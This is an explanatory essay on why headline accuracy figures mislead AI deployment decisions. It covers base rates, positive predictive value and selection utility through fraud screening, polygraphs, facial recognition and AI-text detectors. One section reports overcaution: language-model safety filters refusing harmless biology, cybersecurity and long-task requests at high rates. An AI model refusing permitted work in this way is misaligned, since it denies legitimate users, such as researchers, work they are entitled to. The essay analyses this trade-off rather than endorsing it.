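# Pricing rare errors when deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy

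## The deployment decision and the numbers it starts from

A deployment decision is the choice to put an AI system into use, keep it running or hold it back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a powerful new model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Less powerful systems need the same kind of decision. In July 2025 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is responsible for most welfare benefits, published its review of a machine-learning model used to look for fraud in requests for advance payments. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running,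 and that the department should also retrain it.

The people who decide whether to deploy an AI system rarely get a full account of how it fails. They usually get an average, such as the model being right 99% of the time or 98% of its answers being harmless. A headline reliability figure is an average like this, offered as evidence that a system is safe. Such figures dominate AI safety testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of tests a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones.

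This sort of average is useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same test. It is a poor basis for a release decision, because a 1% error rate over many uses still produces many errors, and one of them may be grave. OpenAI's standard for its more dangerous models is that the risks be "sufficiently minimized", and a pass rate can't determine what counts as sufficient.

### Four outcomes and five rates

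Take a system that screens 1,000,000 benefit claimants for fraud, and suppose that 5,000 of them are in fact committing it. For each claimant the system gives a yes or a no, so there are four possible outcomes. It can flag a fraudster (a true positive) or miss one (a false negative). It can flag an honest claimant (a false positive) or clear one (a true negative). Suppose it flags 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of the honest claimants. The counts are then:

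| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 true positives | 9,950 false positives | 14,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 false negatives | 985,050 true negatives | 985,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates summarise a table like this one.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that truly have the property the system looks for | 5,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.5% |
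| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system flags | 4,500 of 5,000, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of cases without the property that the system flags anyway | 9,950 of 995,000, or 1% |
| Selection ratio | Share of all cases that the system selects, here by flagging them | 14,450 of 1,000,000, or about 1.4% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the system judges correctly | 989,550 of 1,000,000, or 98.96% |

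A false positive rate of 1% means that the system flags one honest claimant in a hundred. The share of flags that are correct is a different quantity, called the positive predictive value, and in this example it is far below 99%. Names also vary between documents. For example, DWP's review of its model calls the selection ratio the "predicted positive rate".

The base rate describes the claimants, while sensitivity and the false positive rate describe how the system treats each kind of claimant. Accuracy mixes the two. Writing b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

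accuracy = b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

With a base rate of 0.5%, the sensitivity term can contribute at most half a percentage point, so nearly all of the 98.96% comes from not flagging honest people.

The figures in the example are invented, but governments do run systems of this type. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, its staff should review. The example's base rate of half a percent is lower than the 2.2% given for benefit fraud in a ministerial answer of October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). But official fraud statistics often measure the share of spending lost to fraud, which may differ from the share of claimants who commit it.

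### The rule that flags nobody

A rule that flags nobody would classify all 995,000 honest claimants correctly and all 5,000 fraudsters incorrectly, for an accuracy of 99.5%. That is more than half a percentage point higher than the screening system's accuracy, even though the rule uses no information from the claims.

The system's accuracy minus the empty rule's is b × s − (1 − b) × f, the share of true positives minus the share of false positives. So a screening system beats the empty rule on accuracy only if it flags more guilty people than innocent ones. This system flags 4,500 guilty people and 9,950 innocent ones, so it falls well short. At the same sensitivity, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.45% to match the rule's accuracy.

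The screening system has value because it finds nine fraudsters in ten, while the empty rule finds none. The empty rule makes fewer errors, 5,000 against 10,450, so it would be the better choice if flagging an honest person did as much damage as missing a fraudster. Accuracy is the right measure for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad, but hardly anybody who runs a fraud department or a welfare rights charity thinks that.

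The problem also appears at moderate base rates. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses the internal states of a video-analysing model to detect whether the model has seen enough evidence. In seven of its twelve test settings, the base rate was between 13% and 29%, so always giving the more common answer would be 71% to 87% accurate. The paper concludes that accuracy could not show what the classifier had learned in those settings, and it bases its main results on other statistics.

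### What accuracy leaves out

The damage a false flag does depends on what the organisation does next. When DWP's model flags a request for an advance, a member of staff decides whether to pay, without knowing that a model picked it out. The median delay for flagged requests that staff approve is one day. In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, matched airline travel records against its list of Child Benefit claimants to find people who had moved abroad and were still drawing the benefit. This was ordinary data matching, not AI. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC, by contrast, stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and asked claimants to prove that they lived in the UK. People who had travelled within the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

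HMRC opened 23,794 of these enquiries. It later confirmed 59% of the cases, about 14,000 claimants, as eligible or dropped them after checking payroll records. Around 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, so the mistaken enquiries affected about 0.2% of them. Anyone reporting a headline reliability figure could truthfully have said that 99.8% of families faced no mistaken enquiry. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any money. That change alone made each mistaken flag much less harmful, without making the matching more accurate.

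No single level of accuracy, then, is good enough for every deployment. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) shows this in simulated teams, where a coordinating program assigns tasks using a model of the rules its teammates follow. When the model's mistakes could not trigger the harmful outcome, the model needed 26% accuracy to break even, however severe that outcome was. When its mistakes could trigger the outcome, the accuracy needed rose from 69% to 82% as the harm grew. A deployment decision therefore needs a price for each kind of error, meaning the loss assigned to one such error.

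The two errors also harm different people. Taxpayers share the cost of missed fraud, so each loses a little, while a false flag harms one household. Some honest households are also more likely to be falsely flagged than others. HMRC's travel records covered flights, so someone who flew out of Northern Ireland, landed in Dublin on the way back and drove home across the border appeared never to have returned. DWP found a milder version of this problem in its model, which was more likely to flag people in some age groups even though its flags in those groups were less likely to be right.

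The decision also depends on what would happen without the system. In the example, 9,950 false flags is a lot compared with checking nobody, but few compared with checking everybody, which would put 995,000 honest people through a review. Checking 14,450 claimants at random would catch about 72 fraudsters, while the system catches 4,500. DWP has faced the same choice of comparison. It ruled out doing nothing, and until it had the model and other data-driven controls, it made all Universal Credit claimants attend an interview before it paid an advance. Similar comparisons are common in safety engineering. The textbook chapter *Safety* suggests that people may accept a delivery robot that occasionally causes accidents if human operators cause many more.

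The figure that DWP publishes for its model is a comparison with random checking: the model is "around 3 times" more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. That is useful to know, but three times a very small number is still small. The department's most senior official, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, gave Parliament the absolute numbers. Over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had picked out, which directly saved less than £5 million. In 2024/25 alone DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. (Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing a good deal more.)

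The example takes the rates as given, but in practice they are estimates, and small mistakes in them matter. If the true false positive rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the system would flag another 4,975 honest people. Sensitivity is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how many fraudsters the system missed, which nobody knows unless someone also investigates a sample of the people it cleared. DWP does send its staff a control group of requests along with the flagged ones, but Schofield explained that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. Its estimate for fraud and error on advances in 2024/25 ranges from zero to £60 million, or 0% to 7.5% of the money paid out.

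DWP's scoring of the model has a further weakness. It counts a flag as correct if a member of staff then refused the request, even if the claimant was honest and the refusal was wrong.

Outsiders have even less information. DWP's public record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the scale of its use under a freedom-of-information exemption. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. These are roughly the numbers needed to fill in the table above. The minister gave none of them, replying that DWP does not use such models to refer claims *directly* for fraud investigation. Presumably this excludes referrals to a member of staff for review, which are what the Advances model produces.

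### The errors of language models

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, is mostly used for tasks other than sorting people into two groups, so its errors are more varied. It can give a wrong answer, give a harmful one, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, or refuse a harmless request. When it works as an agent with access to files or accounts, it can also take a damaging action. The questions about harm, victims, alternatives and certainty apply to each of these errors, and we can't answer any of them from an overall success rate.

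The filters that developers put around language models fit the four outcomes. A needless refusal is a false positive, and a dangerous request that gets through is a false negative. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a selection ratio. It includes both correct and mistaken stops, so nobody can work out the false positive rate from it.

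The average also covered very different groups of users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw the model refuse nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, and that the evaluators behind a test of long tasks saw it refuse about 35% of those tasks. A biologist could not have used the "less than 5%" average to predict how often the model would refuse. Each refusal did limited harm, since a weaker Anthropic model answered instead. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced the false positives but kept a wide safety margin, accepting that the filters would go on blocking some harmless uses. The company judged that letting a serious attack through would be worse than annoying some biologists and security researchers.

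Language model test scores have the same base-rate problem as the fraud example. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant situations come up in real use, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in estimated risk.

Making errors rarer does not always make a system safer. *Safety* uses an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make the tank safer even with thinner walls. In an AI system, a human check or a way to undo an action might serve the same purpose, but a model's accuracy does not show whether the system has either.

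Engineers bring such considerations together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers break the main claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. A headline reliability figure may be one piece of that evidence.

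## Base rates and why most flagged people can be innocent

The screening system described above flags 90% of fraudsters and only 1% of honest claimants, yet a person it flags is probably honest. Of the 14,450 people it flags, 4,500 (31%) are committing fraud. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV). Both the official who opens a flagged file and the claimant need this number.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. It converts the probability that a fraudster triggers a flag into the probability that a flag has found a fraudster. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

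PPV = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all claimants who are fraudsters and trigger a flag. The denominator adds the share who are honest and trigger one. In the example, the fraction is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00995), or 0.31.

The same rule is easier to think about in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds that a flag is right = b / (1 − b) × s / f

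The second factor, s / f, measures how strong the evidence is. Here it is 90, because a fraudster is 90 times as likely as an honest claimant to trigger a flag. A flag is therefore good evidence, and it raises the probability of fraud from 0.5% to 31%. But a flagged claimant is still more likely to be honest than fraudulent, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 199 to 1, which is more than the factor of 90 can offset.

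If the system moves to a different population, its PPV changes even though its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same:

| Base rate | PPV with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 2.2% | 66.9% |
| 1.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.5% | 31.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |

The 2.2% in the table is the ministerial figure for benefit fraud. If it were the share of claimants who cheat, two-thirds of flags would be correct, so a fourfold error in the base rate can change whether a typical flag is more likely to be right or wrong.

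*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when they judged written scenarios. In one scenario, a patient had a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, before being scanned. The scan detects 85% of fractures and wrongly reports a fracture in 25% of healthy wrists, so a positive result raises the chance to only about 15%.

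Loose terminology makes this mistake easier to make. Northeastern University's *Beyond Accuracy* describes a classifier that searches for news articles about the prosecution of pregnant people, and puts its "false positive rate" near 40% because two in five of the articles it returned were irrelevant. That figure is actually the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus the PPV. In the fraud example, the false positive rate is 1% but 69% of flags are wrong, so it matters a good deal which figure a developer quotes.

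### Beating the base rate

The classic statement of the problem comes from clinical psychology. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than a person could make from the base rate alone. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also seen that their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign in people with a disorder as if it were the probability of the disorder in people with the sign.

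For a rare property, the decision from the base rate alone is the rule that flags nobody, and a test beats it only if a flag is more likely right than wrong. The odds formula turns this into a condition that anyone can check before deployment. The odds that a flag is right exceed 1 only if

b / (1 − b) > f / s

For most flagged people to be fraudsters, the odds of the base rate must be greater than the false positive rate divided by the sensitivity. In the example, the odds are 0.0050 and the ratio is 0.0111, so the odds are too low by a factor of about 2.2. Even if the system caught every fraudster, the ratio would fall only to 0.0100. At base rates this low, whether most flagged people are innocent depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

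When a property is common, a test must instead beat the rule of assuming everyone has it. If 80% of patients have a disorder, diagnosing everybody is right 80% of the time, and a test improves on this only if the people it clears are more likely to be healthy than ill.

Meehl and Rosen's standard, like accuracy, treats all errors as equally bad. Someone who thinks a missed fraudster is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false flag would still choose the screening system over a rule that flags nobody.

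*Automating the Expert Eye (2026)* gives a clear example of a test that fails the standard but is still worth having. Its classifier detects a rare event in force spectroscopy, a technique that records forces at the scale of single molecules. Of the 970 recordings in the test set, 13 showed the event. The classifier flagged 89 recordings and found 12 of the 13, so 77 of its flags were wrong and its PPV was 13.5%. It was right on 92% of the recordings, whereas a rule that flagged nothing would have been right on 98.7%. But a false flag here only means that a scientist looks at a graph unnecessarily, and the classifier cut the number of graphs to look at from 970 to 89.

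Some users find false flags useful. When the Northeastern team offered to make its news classifier stricter, the advocacy group using it declined because the irrelevant articles helped it follow related policy debates. But when a system screens people, those it flags rarely benefit from an unnecessary investigation. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction (2026)* points to another harm, alarm fatigue, in which staff who have seen too many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

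### Looking for spies with a polygraph

The best-known official calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy used it to screen its laboratory employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the expected results of such screening in a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It considered two settings of the test, one tuned to catch most spies and one tuned to avoid flagging loyal staff.

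| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail the test | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| PPV | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of employees the test classifies correctly | 84.0% | 99.5% |

With the first setting, security staff would have to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the second, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies would have passed. The second setting would classify 99.5% of people correctly, which is still lower than the 99.9% they would get by trusting everybody.

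Both settings fall far short of Meehl and Rosen's standard. The odds of the base rate are 0.0010, while the false positive rate divided by sensitivity is 0.20 for the first setting and about 0.02 for the second. The council concluded that the polygraph gave the department an "unacceptable choice" between too many false accusations and too many undetected threats.

The real figures were probably worse, because the council deliberately assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. The 57 studies it drew on all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and it is easier to test whether someone took a particular file than whether they have ever revealed a secret. Trained spies may also know how to beat the test, which would make it least sensitive to the people the programme is meant to find.

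The council thought screening could be justified despite a low PPV. It observed that doctors use imperfect tests on large populations, but only occasionally for very rare conditions, and then either the test is far more accurate than a polygraph or a better follow-up test exists. The condition is much more common among people who take the second test, because the first has already ruled out most of the healthy people. The polygraph has no such follow-up test. The council therefore advised that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation and never as grounds for action against an employee. It acknowledged that belief in the polygraph might deter some spies and lead others to confess.

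The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. Testing fewer people produces fewer false accusations, but it raises the share of flagged people who are spies (the PPV) only if spies are more common among those still tested.

### Police facial recognition

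Police searches for wanted people in a crowd look like the same problem, with an even lower base rate. In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and counted 10 false alerts (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). The cameras raised 2,077 alerts over 203 deployments and led to 962 arrests (Jacques, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, 2025).

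On these counts, about 99.5% of alerts were correct, although fewer than one passer-by in a thousand triggered one. Most of a screening system's alerts can be correct despite a low base rate if the false positive rate is lower still, and here it was about 3 in a million. SE Londoner reports from deployment records that 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025.

The Met's own headline figure is a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, which divides the false alerts by all the faces scanned. Dividing them by the alerts gives about 0.5%, a number some 1,400 times larger. Both are legitimate, but only the second describes how far an officer can trust an alert. Two more recent trials show how little the first one reveals:

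| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 3 | 962 |
| Met, Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | about 2 | over 170 |
| British Transport Police, rail trial, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | about 2 | none directly |

The Croydon numbers come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported the numbers for British Transport Police, which polices the railways and spent £320,000 on its scanning. By June, after scanning more than 330,000 faces, the rail trial had produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London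 stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology. Its PPV was therefore zero, based on a single alert, though its false alert rate per face was about as low as the Met's. Either few people on the watchlist passed the station cameras or the software missed them, and we can't tell which from the counts. In August, Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reported that the trial was due to continue until November.

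Nobody can calculate sensitivity for the Metropolitan Police's street deployments either, because the force's register, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has columns for true and false alerts but none for wanted people who walked past unrecognised. The register also shows that a correct alert means only that the software matched the right person. In the first four deployments of January 2026, the cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts, none recorded as false. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases.

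The Met says that officers briefly questioned six of the ten people the software misidentified and did not stop the other four, and that it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert. Some stops last longer. SE Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, for 30 minutes after the system wrongly matched him outside London Bridge station in February 2024. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

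Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court. They lost in April 2026, when the court found that the policy complied with human rights law (Police Professional, *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR*, 2026). But the judges stressed that they were not deciding on the merits of the technology (Judiciary UK, 2026). The Metropolitan Police's response, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gave a slightly newer count of 12 false alerts from more than 3 million faces in 2025.

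Eight of the ten people in the earlier count were Black. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the Met's reply that the sample was very small and that the imbalances it had seen were "not statistically significant". Ten cases are too few to measure a disparity precisely, but they can be enough to detect a big one. Suppose that 40% of the people who walked past the cameras were Black and that the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone. The chance that eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people would then be only about 1%. For that chance to reach 5%, the usual cut-off for significance, about half of the passers-by would have to be Black.

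The Met's reply depends on who was in the crowd. The Green politician Zoë Garbett found that more than half of London's deployments took place in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the city's average, according to London Assembly (2026). That would account for some of the imbalance. The watchlist may account for more, because a false alert occurs when a passer-by resembles someone on the list, and a list with many Black faces will produce more false matches for Black passers-by even if the software treats all groups alike.

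British police also use retrospective facial recognition, which tries to match a face in an existing image, such as one from a crime scene. The evidence of bias is firmer here. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, adds that some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", and had sometimes acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries. The National Research Council warned about the same mistake with the polygraph, where a flag is also a reason to investigate further.

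### AI-text detectors

Universities face a version of the problem in which the base rate may be high, which would change the arithmetic. Teachers check students' essays with AI-text detectors, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Suppose a university checks 20,000 essays with a detector that flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of the others.

If a language model wrote 10% of the essays, the detector flags 1,600 of them along with 180 that students wrote. About 90% of its flags are correct, so it easily meets Meehl and Rosen's standard. If only 1% of the essays are AI-written, it flags 160 of those and 198 student-written ones, so most of the students it flags are innocent. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence of cheating in a class where almost everyone cheats than in one where almost nobody does, and a teacher usually doesn't know which kind of class they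 have.

Being right more often than not is also a low standard for an accusation that could end a student's degree. If the university required 99% of flags to be right, the odds that an essay is AI-written before it is checked would have to be at least 99 times the false positive rate divided by the sensitivity. With this detector, more than 55% of the essays would have to be AI-written.

An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with the number of essays they submit. If each essay carried an independent 1% risk, a student who submitted 30 over a degree would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The student may also have no quick way to clear it up, because no check on who wrote an essay is as simple as a police officer comparing a face with a photograph and asking for identification. Drafts and a conversation about the work can help, but they take time and are less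 conclusive.

### Test sets with too many positives

Developers often measure performance on test sets where the property is far more common than in real life. A random sample of 1,000 claimants from the fraud example would contain about five fraudsters, too few to estimate sensitivity, so it makes sense to add more. But the PPV measured on such a set won't hold in use, where the property is rarer.

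Suppose a screening system is tested on 1,000 fraudsters and 1,000 honest claimants. It flags 900 of the fraudsters and 10 of the honest claimants, so its PPV is 98.9%. Among real claimants, the same system's PPV is 31%, because fraudsters are a hundred times as common in the test set as in reality. The share of flags that are wrong rises from about 1 in 90 to more than 2 in 3.

A test set with an unrealistic class balance, or mix of positives and negatives, can make a system look better than it is. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) describe this as a pitfall specific to rare events in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*. They draw on three systems from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. One finds reports that concern pregnancy, another finds duplicate reports, and the third uses a language model to remove people's names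 from text. They recommend that evaluators use statistics that account for the real base rate and set targets that reflect the consequences of errors.

Some popular statistics avoid the distortion by leaving out the base rate, but this creates a different problem. Balanced accuracy, for example, is the average of sensitivity and the share of negatives that a system correctly clears. The screening system's balanced accuracy is 94.5% whether one claimant in two is a fraudster or one in a million. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting (2026)*, which concerns software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, warns that balanced accuracy can therefore overstate clinical usefulness. When very few patients have the disease, even a small false positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

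Other statistics do change with the base rate, so comparing them across test sets can mislead. The commonly used F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV into one number between 0 and 1. The screening system scores 0.94 on the balanced set and 0.46 on real claimants. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts (2025)* argues that F1 and similar measures contain hidden trade-offs between errors, and that these trade-offs depend on how common the event is. A developer who tunes a system for the best F1 score on a balanced set may therefore pick a setting that raises far too many alarms in practice.

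If a test set's only flaw is that it has the wrong proportion of positive cases, you can easily correct for this by using Bayes' rule with the test's sensitivity and false positive rate and the real base rate. But this works only if the cases are realistic. Noren and colleagues also warn about test sets that lack difficult positives. For example, in a search for duplicate reports, word-for-word copies are much easier to find than two doctors' separate accounts of the same patient.

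Suppose the fraud test included only blatant fraudsters, but half of real fraudsters are subtle ones whom the system catches 50% of the time. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to 70%, and the PPV from 31% to 26%. Unrealistic negatives can inflate the estimated PPV even more. If instead the honest claimants in the test had unusually simple finances and the true false positive rate were 2%, the PPV would drop to 18%. No formula can correct for cases that the test set never contained. Noren and colleagues propose that evaluators complement the statistics with a structured examination of individual cases.

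## Selection ratios and the value of a test

In the examples so far, the number of flags followed from the base rate and the system's error rates. Many organisations instead fix the number in advance. An employer has 20 vacancies, or a fraud team has time for 50 files a week, and the test only determines which applicants or files they select. In the mid-twentieth century, personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, worked out how much a test is worth in this situation. They found that its value depends on much more than validity, the correlation between test scores and the outcome the employer wants to predict.

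A validity of 0 means that the scores are no help in prediction, and a validity of 1 means that they predict perfectly. For a long time, validity was almost the only figure anyone reported about a test. Curtis (1967), in *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation*, looked at 32 abstracts from a 1959 exchange of validity findings in the journal *Personnel Psychology* and found that none gave any numerical evidence of a test's value besides validity.

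Psychologists also disagreed about how to interpret a test's validity. For a validity of 0.50, one index, which measures how much the test shrinks the typical prediction error, gives 13%, while another, the square of the validity, gives 25%. The psychologist H. E. Brogden showed in 1946 that, under the usual statistical assumptions, such a test delivers 50% of the improvement over chance that a perfect test would. None of these readings accounts for how many people the employer hires.

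### The Taylor-Russell tables

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell had asked a more practical question: what share of the people an employer hires with a test will turn out to be satisfactory? Their model calculates this share from the base rate (the share of applicants who are satisfactory), the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired) and the test's validity. The result is a positive predictive value (PPV), with "hired" in place of "flagged" and "satisfactory" in place of "fraudulent".

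The model gives every applicant a test score X and a later job performance Y. Both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the correlation between them is the validity. The employer hires everyone who scores above a cutoff x, and regards everyone who performs above a cutoff y as satisfactory. personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, states the result formally:

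PPV = P(X ≥ x and Y ≥ y) / P(X ≥ x)

The denominator is the selection ratio, which determines x, and the base rate determines y. Taylor and Russell calculated the numerator for many combinations and printed the answers as tables, so that a personnel manager could look them up. These are some of their results for a base rate of 50%, as Curtis reprints them:

| Validity | 5% hired | 20% hired | 50% hired | 80% hired | 95% hired |
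|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 64% | 58% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.35 | 78% | 70% | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.50 | 88% | 78% | 67% | 57% | 52% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 53% |

With a test of validity 0.50, an employer who hires one applicant in 20 gets 88% satisfactory staff. An employer who hires 19 in 20 with the same test gets 52%, hardly better than hiring at random. A selective employer with a weak test can even get a higher share of satisfactory staff than an unselective employer with a perfect one. Hiring the top 5% of applicants with a test of validity 0.25 gives 70% satisfactory staff, while hiring the top 80% with a perfect test gives 63%.

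PPV in the bottom row is limited because an employer who hires more people than there are satisfactory applicants must hire some unsatisfactory ones. Even with a perfect test, the highest possible PPV is then the base rate divided by the selection ratio.

The base rate, the share of applicants who are satisfactory, matters just as much. Suppose the employer uses a test of validity 0.50 to hire half of all applicants. If 50% of applicants are satisfactory, the test raises the share among those hired by 17 percentage points, to 67%. If 90% are satisfactory, it adds 7 points, because there is little room to improve. If 5% are satisfactory, it adds 4 points. Even a perfect test would add only 5, because if every satisfactory applicant were hired, they would still make up only 10% of those hired.

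To find something rare, an organisation has to select few people, and even that may not be enough. O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables* reprints the figures for a base rate of 5%. With a test whose validity is 0.15, an employer who hires only the top 5% of applicants can expect 9% of those hired to succeed. A vendor could fairly advertise that as almost double the base rate, but 91% of the people hired would still fail.

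### From success rates to money

The Taylor-Russell model treats a barely adequate worker and a brilliant one as the same. The employer also has to choose a cutoff for satisfactory work. Roach (1984), in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, a review for the US Air Force, points out that this arbitrary choice affects how useful the test seems.

J. C. Naylor and L. C. Shine removed the line in 1965. They measured how much better the people hired perform, on average, than people hired at random, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely performance varies):

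gain = r × Z

Here r is the test's validity and Z is the average test score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. If scores are normally distributed, Z is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the selection ratio. With a selection ratio of 0.20, Z is about 1.40. A test with a validity of 0.35 therefore gives a gain of 0.35 × 1.40, or 0.49, so the average new employee performs about half a standard deviation better than one hired at random. If the employer hired 80% of applicants, Z would fall to 0.35 and the gain to 0.12.

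Brogden had already shown in 1949 how to turn this gain into money, and in 1957 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser built the cost of testing into the equations. Later researchers added the length of time that employees stay. The resulting Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula gives the selection utility of a test, meaning the gain from selecting with it after paying for the testing:

ΔU = N × T × r × SDy × Z − C

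| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔU | Selection utility, in money |
| N | Number of people hired |
| T | Average time they stay, in years |
| r | Validity of the test |
| SDy | Standard deviation of the yearly value of an employee's work, in money |
| Z | Average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant |
| C | Total cost of testing |

SDy is the extra value, per year, of an employee who performs one standard deviation above the average. It is small for a worker on an assembly line that runs at the same speed whoever works there, and large for someone who leads an advertising team.

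personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility* works through a case. An employer hires 100 people with a test of validity 0.35, at a selection ratio of 0.20. They stay for three years, SDy is $50,000, and the testing costs $75,000. The gross gain is 100 × 3 × 0.35 × $50,000 × 1.40, which comes to $7,349,000 before rounding Z. After the cost of testing, the selection utility is $7,274,000.

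Under this formula, the most valid test may not be the most valuable. In *Utility Analysis*, Cabrera and Raju compare several cases in which an employer hires 40% of applicants. If SDy is $30,000, a gain in validity of 0.25 is worth $7,243 per person hired. If SDy is $5,000, a gain of 0.65 is worth only $3,139. An organisation should therefore look hardest for better tests for the decisions where good and bad choices differ most in value.

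### The test against current practice

The $7.27 million is the gain over hiring people at random, which almost no employer does. *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes* (Sturman and Judge, 1995) cites survey figures in which 97% of organisations in the United States check references and 81% hold interviews. The value of a new test is therefore only what it adds to these methods.

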